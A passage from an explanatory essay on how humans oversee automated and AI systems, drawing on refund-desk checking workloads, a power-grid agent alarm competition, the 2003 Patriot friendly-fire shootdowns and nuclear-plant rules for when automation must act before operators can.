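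A more serious difficulty is that the easiest cases for the AI are often easy for people too. The example assumes that every request takes 50 seconds by hand. If routine requests took 30 seconds and the others 70, the average would still be 50, but the AI would save only 20 seconds on each routine request, and the limit on sorting time would halve to ten seconds. So m should be the manual time for cases inside the region, which may be well below the overall average.

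Building, testing and approving the region also takes staff time. At the refund desk, the AI saves 20 seconds per request, or 20 minutes in each working hour. If the region took 60 hours of staff time to prepare, the shop would need 180 working hours to recover that time, and more if it had to revise the boundary often.

Few organisations are likely to have good figures for these quantities. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain that tests of agents based on language models focus on the agent's accuracy and don't systematically measure the time people spend giving feedback. A manager could time a few dozen checks and manual decisions before choosing a region, which would take little time compared with the time lost if checking turned out to be slower than doing the work.

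### When the boundary is in the wrong place

All these calculations assume that the boundary sorts cases correctly. According to Liu and Xu, people may intervene too late if the boundary is too wide, and if it is too narrow, they have to take over so often that they tire and the system becomes inefficient.

Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, proposed a way to set such a boundary for an agent like a household robot. A model would score each action's potential harm from 0 to 1, and the robot would ask permission only for actions that scored above a threshold. People would label a sample of actions by whether they would want the robot to ask. The designer would then set the threshold as high as possible while ensuring that the robot still asked about, for example, 95% of the actions people wanted to be asked about. The robot would carry out the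 other 5% without asking. A lower threshold would reduce that share but interrupt people more often.

Spielberg and Azaria gave examples of both kinds of mistake. A simple model might flag "Add some detergent to the laundry!" because detergent is dangerous in food. It might miss "Put the baby on the balcony!", which contains no dangerous word but could be deadly on a freezing day. They suggested that owners could list people and objects so valuable that the robot must always ask before doing anything involving them. They presented this as a concept and left building a model to later work.

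It can also be hard to tell which cases are important. Relins and Birks give the example of an AI that summarises police incident reports. A senior officer may rely on a summary to decide whether someone at risk needs protection, even though writing it looks like routine paperwork. The stakes depend on how other people use the output, and the person who decided which cases the AI should handle may never learn how it was used.

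A safer boundary uses features that someone can observe when the case arrives, and sends doubtful cases to the supervisor. At the refund desk, sending a routine request to the supervisor by mistake takes up 40 seconds of their time, while giving the AI a damage claim by mistake may lead the shop to make a wrong payment. It therefore makes sense to draw the boundary slightly too narrowly.

The manager can't find the second kind of mistake from workload figures. Suppose the boundary wrongly lets in a fifth of the difficult requests, and the supervisor gives each of them the usual 10-second check. The supervisor's workload falls from 50% to 43%, so the desk seems to be running better while more errors get through. To detect this, someone has to thoroughly examine a sample of cases from inside the region, including some the supervisor has already passed.

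Relins and Birks also raise the more basic objection that a boundary doesn't turn a general-purpose model into a narrow tool. They want public bodies to classify a system by the model inside it, however narrow the task seems. How much this matters depends largely on what the AI can produce. If the refund AI can only approve or decline, the manager can compare a few thousand of its decisions with known answers and get a useful error rate. If it also writes to the customer, it might promise something the shop doesn't offer, and the error rate for refund decisions doesn't cover that. The boundary therefore has to limit the AI's outputs as well as the situations where it acts. The manager should also repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model, because its errors may change too.

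### What happens to the supervisor

Short checks can become careless. The refund AI decides about 30 requests an hour. If one in a hundred is wrong, the supervisor will see an error about once every three hours and twenty minutes, and almost every check will confirm that the AI was right. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that people do poorly at this kind of watching.

Limiting the AI to the region frees up time that the supervisor can use for better checks. Doubling the routine check to 20 seconds would raise the supervisor's workload from 50% to 58% and the mean wait from 22 to 29 seconds. The manager could also plant a few known errors and count how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches very few, the manager should consider whether the AI's error rate inside the region would be acceptable with no checking at all.

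Bainbridge's objection about lost practice is harder to answer, especially as new staff may learn how the orders and payments work by handling simple refunds. Giving the AI only the narrow region preserves more practice than giving it everything, because the supervisor still decides half of the requests by hand. The manager can also return some easy cases to the supervisor. If one in ten routine requests were returned at random, the workload would rise from 50% to 53% and the mean wait from 22 to 25 seconds. The AI could record what it would have decided on these requests, so that the manager could regularly compare its decisions with the supervisor's. Returning cases works only where a person can safely do the task by hand. For rare emergencies, Bainbridge's other suggestion, practice on a simulator, is more realistic.

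Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes the burden of verifying too much from the loss of vigilance when too little happens. He notes that the same person can have both problems on the same day, and that they call for almost opposite responses. Limiting the AI to a narrow set of situations mainly reduces the burden of verifying, and could make the loss of vigilance worse if the person has only easy cases to confirm. The refund supervisor is better off because harder work arrives between the checks. If another department took that work, the supervisor would have only the short checks left.

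### Slowing the AI or checking a sample

Limiting the AI to some situations is one way to bring checking back within a person's capacity. Another is to have the AI wait for approval each time. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, generally favours requiring active consent over letting the operator step in only when something looks wrong. It argues that giving consent keeps people engaged and makes them less inclined to trust the machine automatically. However, a supervisor with too many decisions to approve may start approving them without reading them.

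Slowing the AI works best where the AI creates the work, such as when it writes documents for someone to review. At the refund desk, customers set the pace, so a slower AI would only add to the delay. If an AI produced its own items, with the same mixture of 10-second and 100-second checks, it would have to slow from one item a minute to about one every 172 seconds to bring the mean wait down to 22 seconds, which would cut its output by nearly two-thirds.

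Checking only a sample of decisions keeps the AI at full speed. If the refund supervisor checked one decision in five at random, the work would average 11 seconds per request and take up 18% of the supervisor's time. A single wrong refund would have a four-in-five chance of going unchecked. But if the same fault affected ten refunds, the supervisor would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming the checks themselves were reliable. Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated faults but poor at preventing individual harm. As Baum and Laux explain, a review after the event can correct only the system's future behaviour.

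In a field study lasting several months, described in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between a learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Besides their ordinary teaching, the tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before using it, and updated the assistant with it only once during the study.

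The researchers then changed the software. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and the tutors valued a feature for sharing comments with each other, but they still doubted their impact. Reviewers who use the filter to choose conversations that look interesting may find more faults, but their sample no longer gives a fair estimate of how often the AI goes wrong. With only eight tutors in one course, the study is better evidence about how reviewing feels than about how many errors reviewers catch.

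### An attention budget for the power grid

The AI can also call for help when it expects trouble. With this arrangement, the AI judges which situations it can handle, and the person can do something else until it calls. It has to call early enough for the person to help, but not so often that the person stops paying attention.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a competition with 100 participants. The AI agents had to run a simulated electricity grid through 24 separate weeks, in steps of five minutes. They could switch lines on or off, rearrange connections at substations or change how much each power plant produced. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. An overloaded line switched off after a short time, which could overload others. The week ended in failure if the grid no longer met all the demand.

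An agent could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited attention. The budget grew by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three, so an agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours to raise another.

An alarm counted only if the agent raised it between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator could not study the problem with less than ten minutes left, and that an alarm more than an hour ahead was too vague. An agent received 100 points for avoiding a blackout and lost 200 for failing to give valid warning of one. A valid alarm earned up to 100 points, with the most for one raised 35 minutes ahead, and lost a third of them if it named the wrong area. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the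 cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave valid warning of five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up of four. The winner also raised fewer alarms, 0.63 a day against 0.78, and had too little budget for an alarm only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. The winner planned up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload.

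Some of the good timing was luck. In two of the weeks, both agents raised their last alarm at about the right moment and then ran out of budget. They would probably have raised another if they could. In the blackouts without valid warning, the alarm often came too late because the grid collapsed soon after the opponent cut a high-voltage line. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

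After the competition, they ran a simpler test that gave the same alarm rules to two agents. One took no action, and the other searched for ways to relieve overloads. Neither completed any of the 24 scenarios. With a basic rule that raised an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded, the passive agent warned successfully in 14 scenarios and the active one in 10. With a better rule, which also simulated losing further lines, these figures rose to 21 and 13.

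The passive agent's failures were easier to predict because an overload usually led to a blackout. The active agent could often get out of simple trouble, so the alarm rule wasted its limited alarms on problems the agent then solved, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes. Marot and colleagues suggested training a model to raise the alarms instead of writing rules for them. Their result suggests that calling for help at the right time may become harder as an agent becomes more capable, although it comes from only two agents and a few hand-written rules.

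No human operators took part in the competition. The budget counts every alarm as equally demanding and every operator as ready to respond, so the competition tested whether agents could raise alarms at the right moments, not whether people would have prevented the blackouts. A fixed boundary that handed over control only after the line had failed would not have solved the problem of sudden collapse either. To leave the operator the ten minutes that Marot and colleagues considered the minimum, the boundary would have to keep the AI out of conditions in which losing a single line could bring down the grid.

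## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and the time they had to intervene

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In the better documented case, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

### How the computer and the crew divided the work

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew is supposed to judge whether the track is a valid target, using information the computer lacks, such as what headquarters knows about friendly flights.

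In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the operator is on the loop. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify.

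Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Its rules were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. He thinks the apparent success led the Army to trust the automatic mode too much.

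In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe the switch to automatic mode as "trading" control. The operator hands the engagement to the computer and can take it back, whereas in "shared" control the operator and computer handle different parts of the job at the same time. In Patriot's automatic mode, the crew could stop a shot but had few points at which to influence how the computer chose and engaged its targets.

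### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer, so they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

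The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by flight profile, using criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began to descend. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

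The aircraft's identification equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The RAF had a procedure for flying with broken identification equipment, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

The battery also lacked information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, and could check only the encrypted Mode 4. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the Tornado might have stopped both signals. It thought it likely, however, that a crew with better information about the airspace would have recognised the aircraft as friendly.

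The crew's check was weaker than it looked because the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew challenged the track and got no reply, they were largely repeating the computer's test, and the same fault made both fail. More time would have helped only if the information on the screen had changed.

The Ministry of Defence says that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the target had really been a missile. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the one minute the crew had to decide, since the three minutes cover the whole engagement.

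The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US inquiry blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures without negligence. The RAF inquiry listed the transponder failure as one of several factors, along with the Patriot criteria, the rules for firing, the training, and flight routes planned without taking account of where the batteries were.

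The two findings are compatible, because a crew can correctly follow poor rules. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) uses the accident to argue that investigators should examine how the parts of a system interact as well as which part broke. On this view, more reliable identification equipment would have prevented this accident but left the broad criteria in place for the next aircraft whose equipment failed.

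### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Without this approval step, the system fired by default.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. According to the official summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified a missile and decided that it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch.

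Hawley gives a different account of that order. He attributes the false ballistic missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the command centre then said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot what the order would do.

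It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone meant to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but says the official summary gave no further detail. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because the same order could prepare a launcher or fire it, depending on the mode, and the person taking the approval step did not realise it was the final one.

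The agreement between the batteries and the command centre was also less reassuring than it seemed. Several reports are much stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent. The same interference may have affected several radars, or people may have interpreted an unclear track in light of a report they had already heard. The official summary did not explain why the operators were fooled, so neither explanation is certain.

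The accounts of discipline differ too. US Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What Hawley and colleagues concluded

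In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who joined the study that followed, concluded that the Army had trusted the automation naively and had not prepared its crews to oversee it. The Army had also treated supervision as an easier version of manual control rather than as a different job.

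Hawley and colleagues traced part of the problem to training. The official inquiries had criticised Patriot courses that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Trainees learned facts and rules in the classroom, then practised operating the controls in a simulator. They had little practice at the step in between, working out what was happening and deciding what to do.

A crew that has learned to fire whenever it sees a certain symbol is applying a fixed rule, as the computer already does. The crew might catch a mechanical fault, but it adds little independent judgement about whether the symbol is right.

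Hawley and colleagues recommended realistic scenarios, detailed feedback and enough time to develop expertise. They cited research from similar fields in which experts needed less effort to stay aware of a situation and recovered that awareness faster after an interruption. They also acknowledged that simulators cannot prepare crews for faults nobody has thought of.

Good supervision seems to require fairly continuous and meaningful interaction with the system, but automation is often meant to remove the need for that interaction. Training can reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, but it does not remove this conflict. It also could not have replaced the data link missing from the battery that shot down the Tornado.

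Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 without effect and so had reason to see the 2003 losses as confirmation. However, the RAF inquiry also criticised the training and the crews' instruction to trust the system, which makes his diagnosis more credible than his account alone would.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

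The Board also examined the two shootdowns and a third incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery they believed to be an enemy missile site. The encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share data as well as people assumed, so a battery "can be very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

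Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, a rate of about one in 20,000. But it fired on only eleven targets in all, nine missiles and those two aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against friends. If Iraq had launched 200 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the two mistakes would have made up only 1% of engagements. A crew could then reasonably have trusted an alarm much more, even with identical equipment.

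The calculation leaves out false tracks that never led to a launch, and many of the 41,000 flights may have passed nowhere near a Patriot battery, so it is a poor estimate of how often the computer misclassified aircraft. It does show that when real missiles are rare, even a low error rate per flight can make a large share of alarms false.

The Defense Science Board recommended better identification and data sharing, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also expected future wars to be more demanding, with Patriot crews defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators would then have more decisions to make and probably less time for each. The Board's public summary does not explain how they would make those decisions in time.

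### The automatic mode as a region

Automatic fire can be read as limited to one region of the situation space, although the inquiries did not analyse it this way. The region consisted of tracks that the computer classified as certain kinds of missile, and the classification criteria formed its boundary. Automatic engagement was reasonable for real ballistic missiles because approving each step would take too long. The friendly aircraft were lost when the system or its operators classified them as threats that called for a fast response.

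The Tornado fits this reading best. The criteria covered missiles from around the world, although the battery only needed to recognise those Iraq might fire. Tighter criteria would have shrunk the region and might have excluded the Tornado. They could also have excluded a real missile with an unusual flight path, which would be a serious mistake for a battery protecting troops. A sensible boundary therefore depends on how likely each threat is in that war and on what the computer can recognise.

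The Tornado battery may not have been in automatic mode. Hawley connects both losses to the Army's reliance on that mode, but the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. If the crew did authorise the shot, a person was in the loop and did not catch the misclassification. The boundary would then not have triggered the missile by itself, but it would still have failed as a guide to the crew's decision.

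Tighter criteria might not have saved the F/A-18. If interference had created a track that looked like a ballistic missile, that track could have met the tighter criteria too. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors, which would allow limits based on where a track is instead of what it looks like. A battery could require approval before firing at anything in a corridor. This would help only if the radar placed the track correctly, and an enemy who discovered the corridor might send a missile through it.

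Commanders could also limit when the automatic mode is used, for example to periods when they expect a missile attack and few friendly aircraft are nearby. But such limits do not help much if the people who control the mode lose track of whether the system is allowed to fire. The second shootdown happened after commanders had already restricted automatic fire.

### Later changes and later losses

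By May 2004, the UK was implementing its inquiry's recommendations, which included checking every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and modifying the Tornado to show a cockpit warning whenever the signal failed. Hawley, who led the US Army's internal work on operator vigilance, wrote in 2017 that the Army still did not fully grasp how much Patriot's surroundings differed from those Safeguard was built for.

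Better technology has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser's carrier group had been defending itself against missiles and drones from the Houthi movement in Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the group's first sign of serious trouble came when its legal adviser noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and that someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

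The admiral's staff had enough people to watch the screens, but the warning came from someone whose main job was legal advice. The officer who led the inquiry recommended sending its report to dozens of Navy units so that they could change their practices.

*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) compares the *Gettysburg* shootdown with the 2003 losses and with the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, apparently to friendly fire. All six crew members survived. Newdick argues that different threats increasingly arrive together and that identification systems do not always work as advertised, especially when allies use different equipment. He wrote on the day of the Kuwait losses, before their cause was established, and he does not attribute the *Gettysburg* shootdown to an automatic launch. These cases are therefore better evidence that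 identification remains difficult than that automatic fire is unsafe.

### Is a person on the loop really in control?

The argument for keeping a person on the loop starts with the need for speed. Hawley and colleagues thought that faster threats and the complexity of air defence had made automation unavoidable. JAPCC generally prefers active consent but makes an exception when there is almost no time to respond. If the system acts while a person watches, that person may still be able to stop it, which would not be possible with a fully autonomous weapon.

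A supervisor can also have information that the computer lacks. In the Tornado case, the RAF inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have changed the crew's judgement. This suggests that the crew's role was useful, but that the Army had not given them what they needed to perform it.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence, takes the opposing view that such control is often nominal. It examines the Patriot losses alongside three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. In 2003, Patriot crews had little time and poor information, and had been trained to trust the machine. A supervisor in that position may do little to prevent a mistake but still be blamed for it, as Hawley thought had happened to the tactical director.

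A stop button gives a supervisor real control mainly when the supervisor can learn something the computer has missed in time to act on it. A better data link might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado do that. It would help less against a ballistic missile that arrives before anyone can compare sources. In that case, people have more influence beforehand, when they choose the classification criteria, the flight corridors and the conditions for switching to automatic mode.

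## Nuclear plants, where automation acts before operators can

Patriot crews used automatic fire against missiles that arrived too fast for a person to approve each step. Designers of nuclear plants also automate responses that people would be too slow to make, but they choose them before the plant runs, based on a time limit. Automatic equipment handles any fault that needs a response within a set period, often 30 minutes, and designers rely on operators in their safety analysis only after that.

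This equipment is conventional automation with no AI, but it shows what engineers expect of a machine when nobody can check its actions in time.

### Acting on fixed limits

A reactor protection system measures quantities such as pressure and temperature, and acts when one passes a set limit, typically by shutting the reactor down. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, uses these systems as an example of automation, which follows rules written in advance. The regulators reserve "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated.

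In the United States, most safety systems start automatically, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved relying on operators instead in only a few cases. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) repeats the agency's position that operator action cannot replace automatic protection of safety limits.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also limits what operators can do to a safety system once it has started. According to its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), operators should be able to start a safety system before it starts itself, and to step in if it fails. Unlike most supervisors on the loop, however, they should not be able to stop a system that is responding correctly to a fault.

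This makes sense because an unnecessary shutdown loses electricity and puts some strain on the plant, while a missed one could damage the reactor. A Patriot battery had no such safe default, since firing at a friendly aircraft and failing to fire at a missile could both kill people.

### The 30-minute rule

ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for fast faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The equipment must also be large enough to work unaided for about that long. A cooling system, for example, needs enough water that nobody has to refill it early in the emergency.

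ONR quotes similar rules from two international bodies. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association says that operators should not need to start safety systems in the first 30 minutes, and that designers must justify any exception. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The European association counts from the start of the fault, but ONR counts from when operators receive an indication of it. If an instrument takes five minutes to reveal a fault, ONR starts counting five minutes later than the association does.

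The rule adds a minimum delay to the usual comparison between the time people need and the time available. With every time measured from the first indication, it works like this:

credited start = 30 minutes or the time needed to diagnose the fault and plan a response, whichever is longer

credited start + time to carry out the action < latest time at which the safety system can start and still work

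Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 minutes to open the right valves. The analysis assumes the crew starts opening the valves at 30 minutes and finishes at 35. If the valves must be open within 50 minutes, the designer can leave the job to the crew, with 15 minutes to spare. If the deadline is 25 minutes, the designer should automate the job, even though the crew would probably finish in 17.

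ONR's reason for the delay is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms before they understand what has happened. The risk of error falls as they get time to think. ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would depend on the fault and the plant. The rule's main purpose is to make designers build equipment that does not depend on quick human action.

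ONR allows exceptions where the person already knows what is happening and has little to decide. A crane driver who hears an alarm, for instance, is already handling the load and only has to stop the crane. The rule also applies only to faults within the plant's "design basis", the faults its designers must plan for. When analysts estimate the probability of accidents, or study more severe ones, they use realistic times instead. ONR still advises caution about quick human action in a severe accident, because operators will have experienced one only in exercises and limited simulations.

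### Evidence on how fast operators respond

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) took a more detailed approach in its standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. The edition published as ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set minimum times that a design had to provide before its safety analysis could count on an operator. They were not targets for training or procedures. The times depended on how often engineers expected the fault to occur, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set out:

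| Type of fault | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 5 min | 1 min, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 min |
| Infrequent | 10 min | 3 min, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 min |
| Very rare ("limiting") | 20 min | 5 min, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 min |

Lee and colleagues, engineers at a Korean company, compared these times with Korean practice, which counted on operators only after 30 minutes for the faults they studied. One fault was a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor circuit. The American design on which the Korean plants were based was allowed to count on operators after 10 minutes. The 1994 standard would give 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how engineers classified the break.

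They considered 30 minutes too cautious, because assuming that coolant escapes for longer makes the calculated consequences worse. They also wrote that someone would need to verify the shorter times for Korean plants before using them.

An earlier experiment tested a draft of the standard. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) put 24 crews from three electricity companies through ten simulated faults. For most faults, they measured the time from the alarm to the first correct manual action. They then estimated the time within which 95% of crews would respond.

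These times ranged from 22 seconds to almost six and a half minutes, and they did not rise with the supposed severity of the fault. The 22-second time was for damaged fuel, the experiment's only very rare fault, for which the draft allowed 20 minutes. Two of the seven moderately frequent faults took longer than the five minutes allowed, but the slower of these was timed from the fault itself, which came before any alarm.

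The clarity of the signals seemed to matter more than the type of fault. Crews reacted quickly when an alarm pointed clearly to one simple action. They took nearly six minutes to respond to a leaking relief valve, partly because someone had to walk to a panel behind the main controls and read a temperature recorder to find out which valve was leaking. Beare and colleagues called the draft's fixed times arbitrary and doubted that they should vary with the type of fault.

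The experiment does not show that 30 minutes is far too long. The crews knew they were in a simulator, so they probably felt little of the stress that the rule is meant to allow for. The clock also stopped when any member of a crew took the first correct action, which may come well before anyone fully understands the fault.

Crews omitted 5.4% of the steps that their procedures specifically required, although some of these omissions were minor. They tended to omit more steps when responding to faults that they acted on quickly. This fits the idea that haste causes mistakes, but the pattern is based on eight faults and could easily be chance.

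The standard's 5, 10 and 20 minutes for diagnosis were already in the draft that Beare and colleagues tested in 1982. They cannot have come from the 1984 simulator measurements that Lee and colleagues say the standard's times drew on, though those measurements may have supported them. In 1995, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS) advised the NRC against using the standard to decide which actions to automate, because the technical basis was not available for review (ACRS, *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17*, 2000).

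The NRC's *Item B-17* records its rough assumptions from 1982 that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and operators once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. If these were right, waiting would make operators ten times more reliable, but they would still fail ten times as often as automatic controls. The NRC used these figures to set priorities and described their uncertainties as very large. It closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, judging that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

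The NRC still expected plants to justify the times they gave their operators. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, a 1996 change to the emergency procedures assumed that a crew had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply after a small leak. This involved automatic valve movements and more than ten manual actions. The crew would have the least time if one of the automatic valves failed to close, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure. The NRC found that the company had not adequately justified the change.

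*Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (ANS, 2019) covers methods for calculating and validating the time that manual actions need. It replaced the 1994 edition, and ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

### Why a trip circuit is easier to check than a neural network

Engineers can allow a protection system to act without approval because they can check its logic beforehand. For example, a simple circuit might shut down the reactor if at least two of its four pressure sensors read above a limit. Each reading is either above the limit or not, so an engineer can test all 16 combinations. According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, reactor operators can memorise such logic circuits and readily notice when one is not working as expected.

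A neural network has no written rule of this kind. Training adjusts a large number of internal values until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody can read from those values the limit at which the network would shut down the reactor. Engineers can test it in many situations, but they cannot test every situation or safely assume that it will behave similarly in the rest. The three regulators write that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety, and that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. If the AI keeps learning in service, earlier test results may soon stop applying.

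Rules that people can inspect may still be wrong for the job. Patriot also used fixed rules to recognise missiles, and they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado jet. A pressure limit is safer partly because pressure is closely connected to the danger, whereas Patriot had to infer what an object was from how it flew.

### Four categories of nuclear AI

The regulators' 2024 paper sorts AI systems into four "regions" by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without people. These regions classify whole systems and do not define the situations in which an AI may act.

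| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI decides, with supervision or with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

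Regions three and four differ in whether a person can verify the AI's output before it takes effect. In region four, a person might be able to verify the output, but not within a reasonable time. An AI that recommends a new maintenance schedule for emergency pumps belongs in region three, because engineers can spend a week checking the schedule. An AI that adjusts the pumps during an emergency belongs in region four, because even a correct check would be useless if it took an hour.

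Region three is still risky even though engineers have time to check, because a mistake they miss could stay hidden in the plant for years. If several plants used the same AI, they could all have the same fault. The three regulators therefore ask for a robust verification process. In region four, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must be able to limit the harm when it doesn't. The regulators expect some uses to be very hard to justify.

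An AI can also affect safety when it is used in a category where failure seems harmless. In the regulators' example, an AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary shutdowns, which cause more reactor shutdowns and more demands on the protection system. If that system failed once in 10,000 demands, as the NRC assumed for automatic controls, going from one demand a year to five would raise the yearly chance of a failure from about 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000.

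The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and its categories do not come with a way to calculate risk.

### Limits, modules and monitoring

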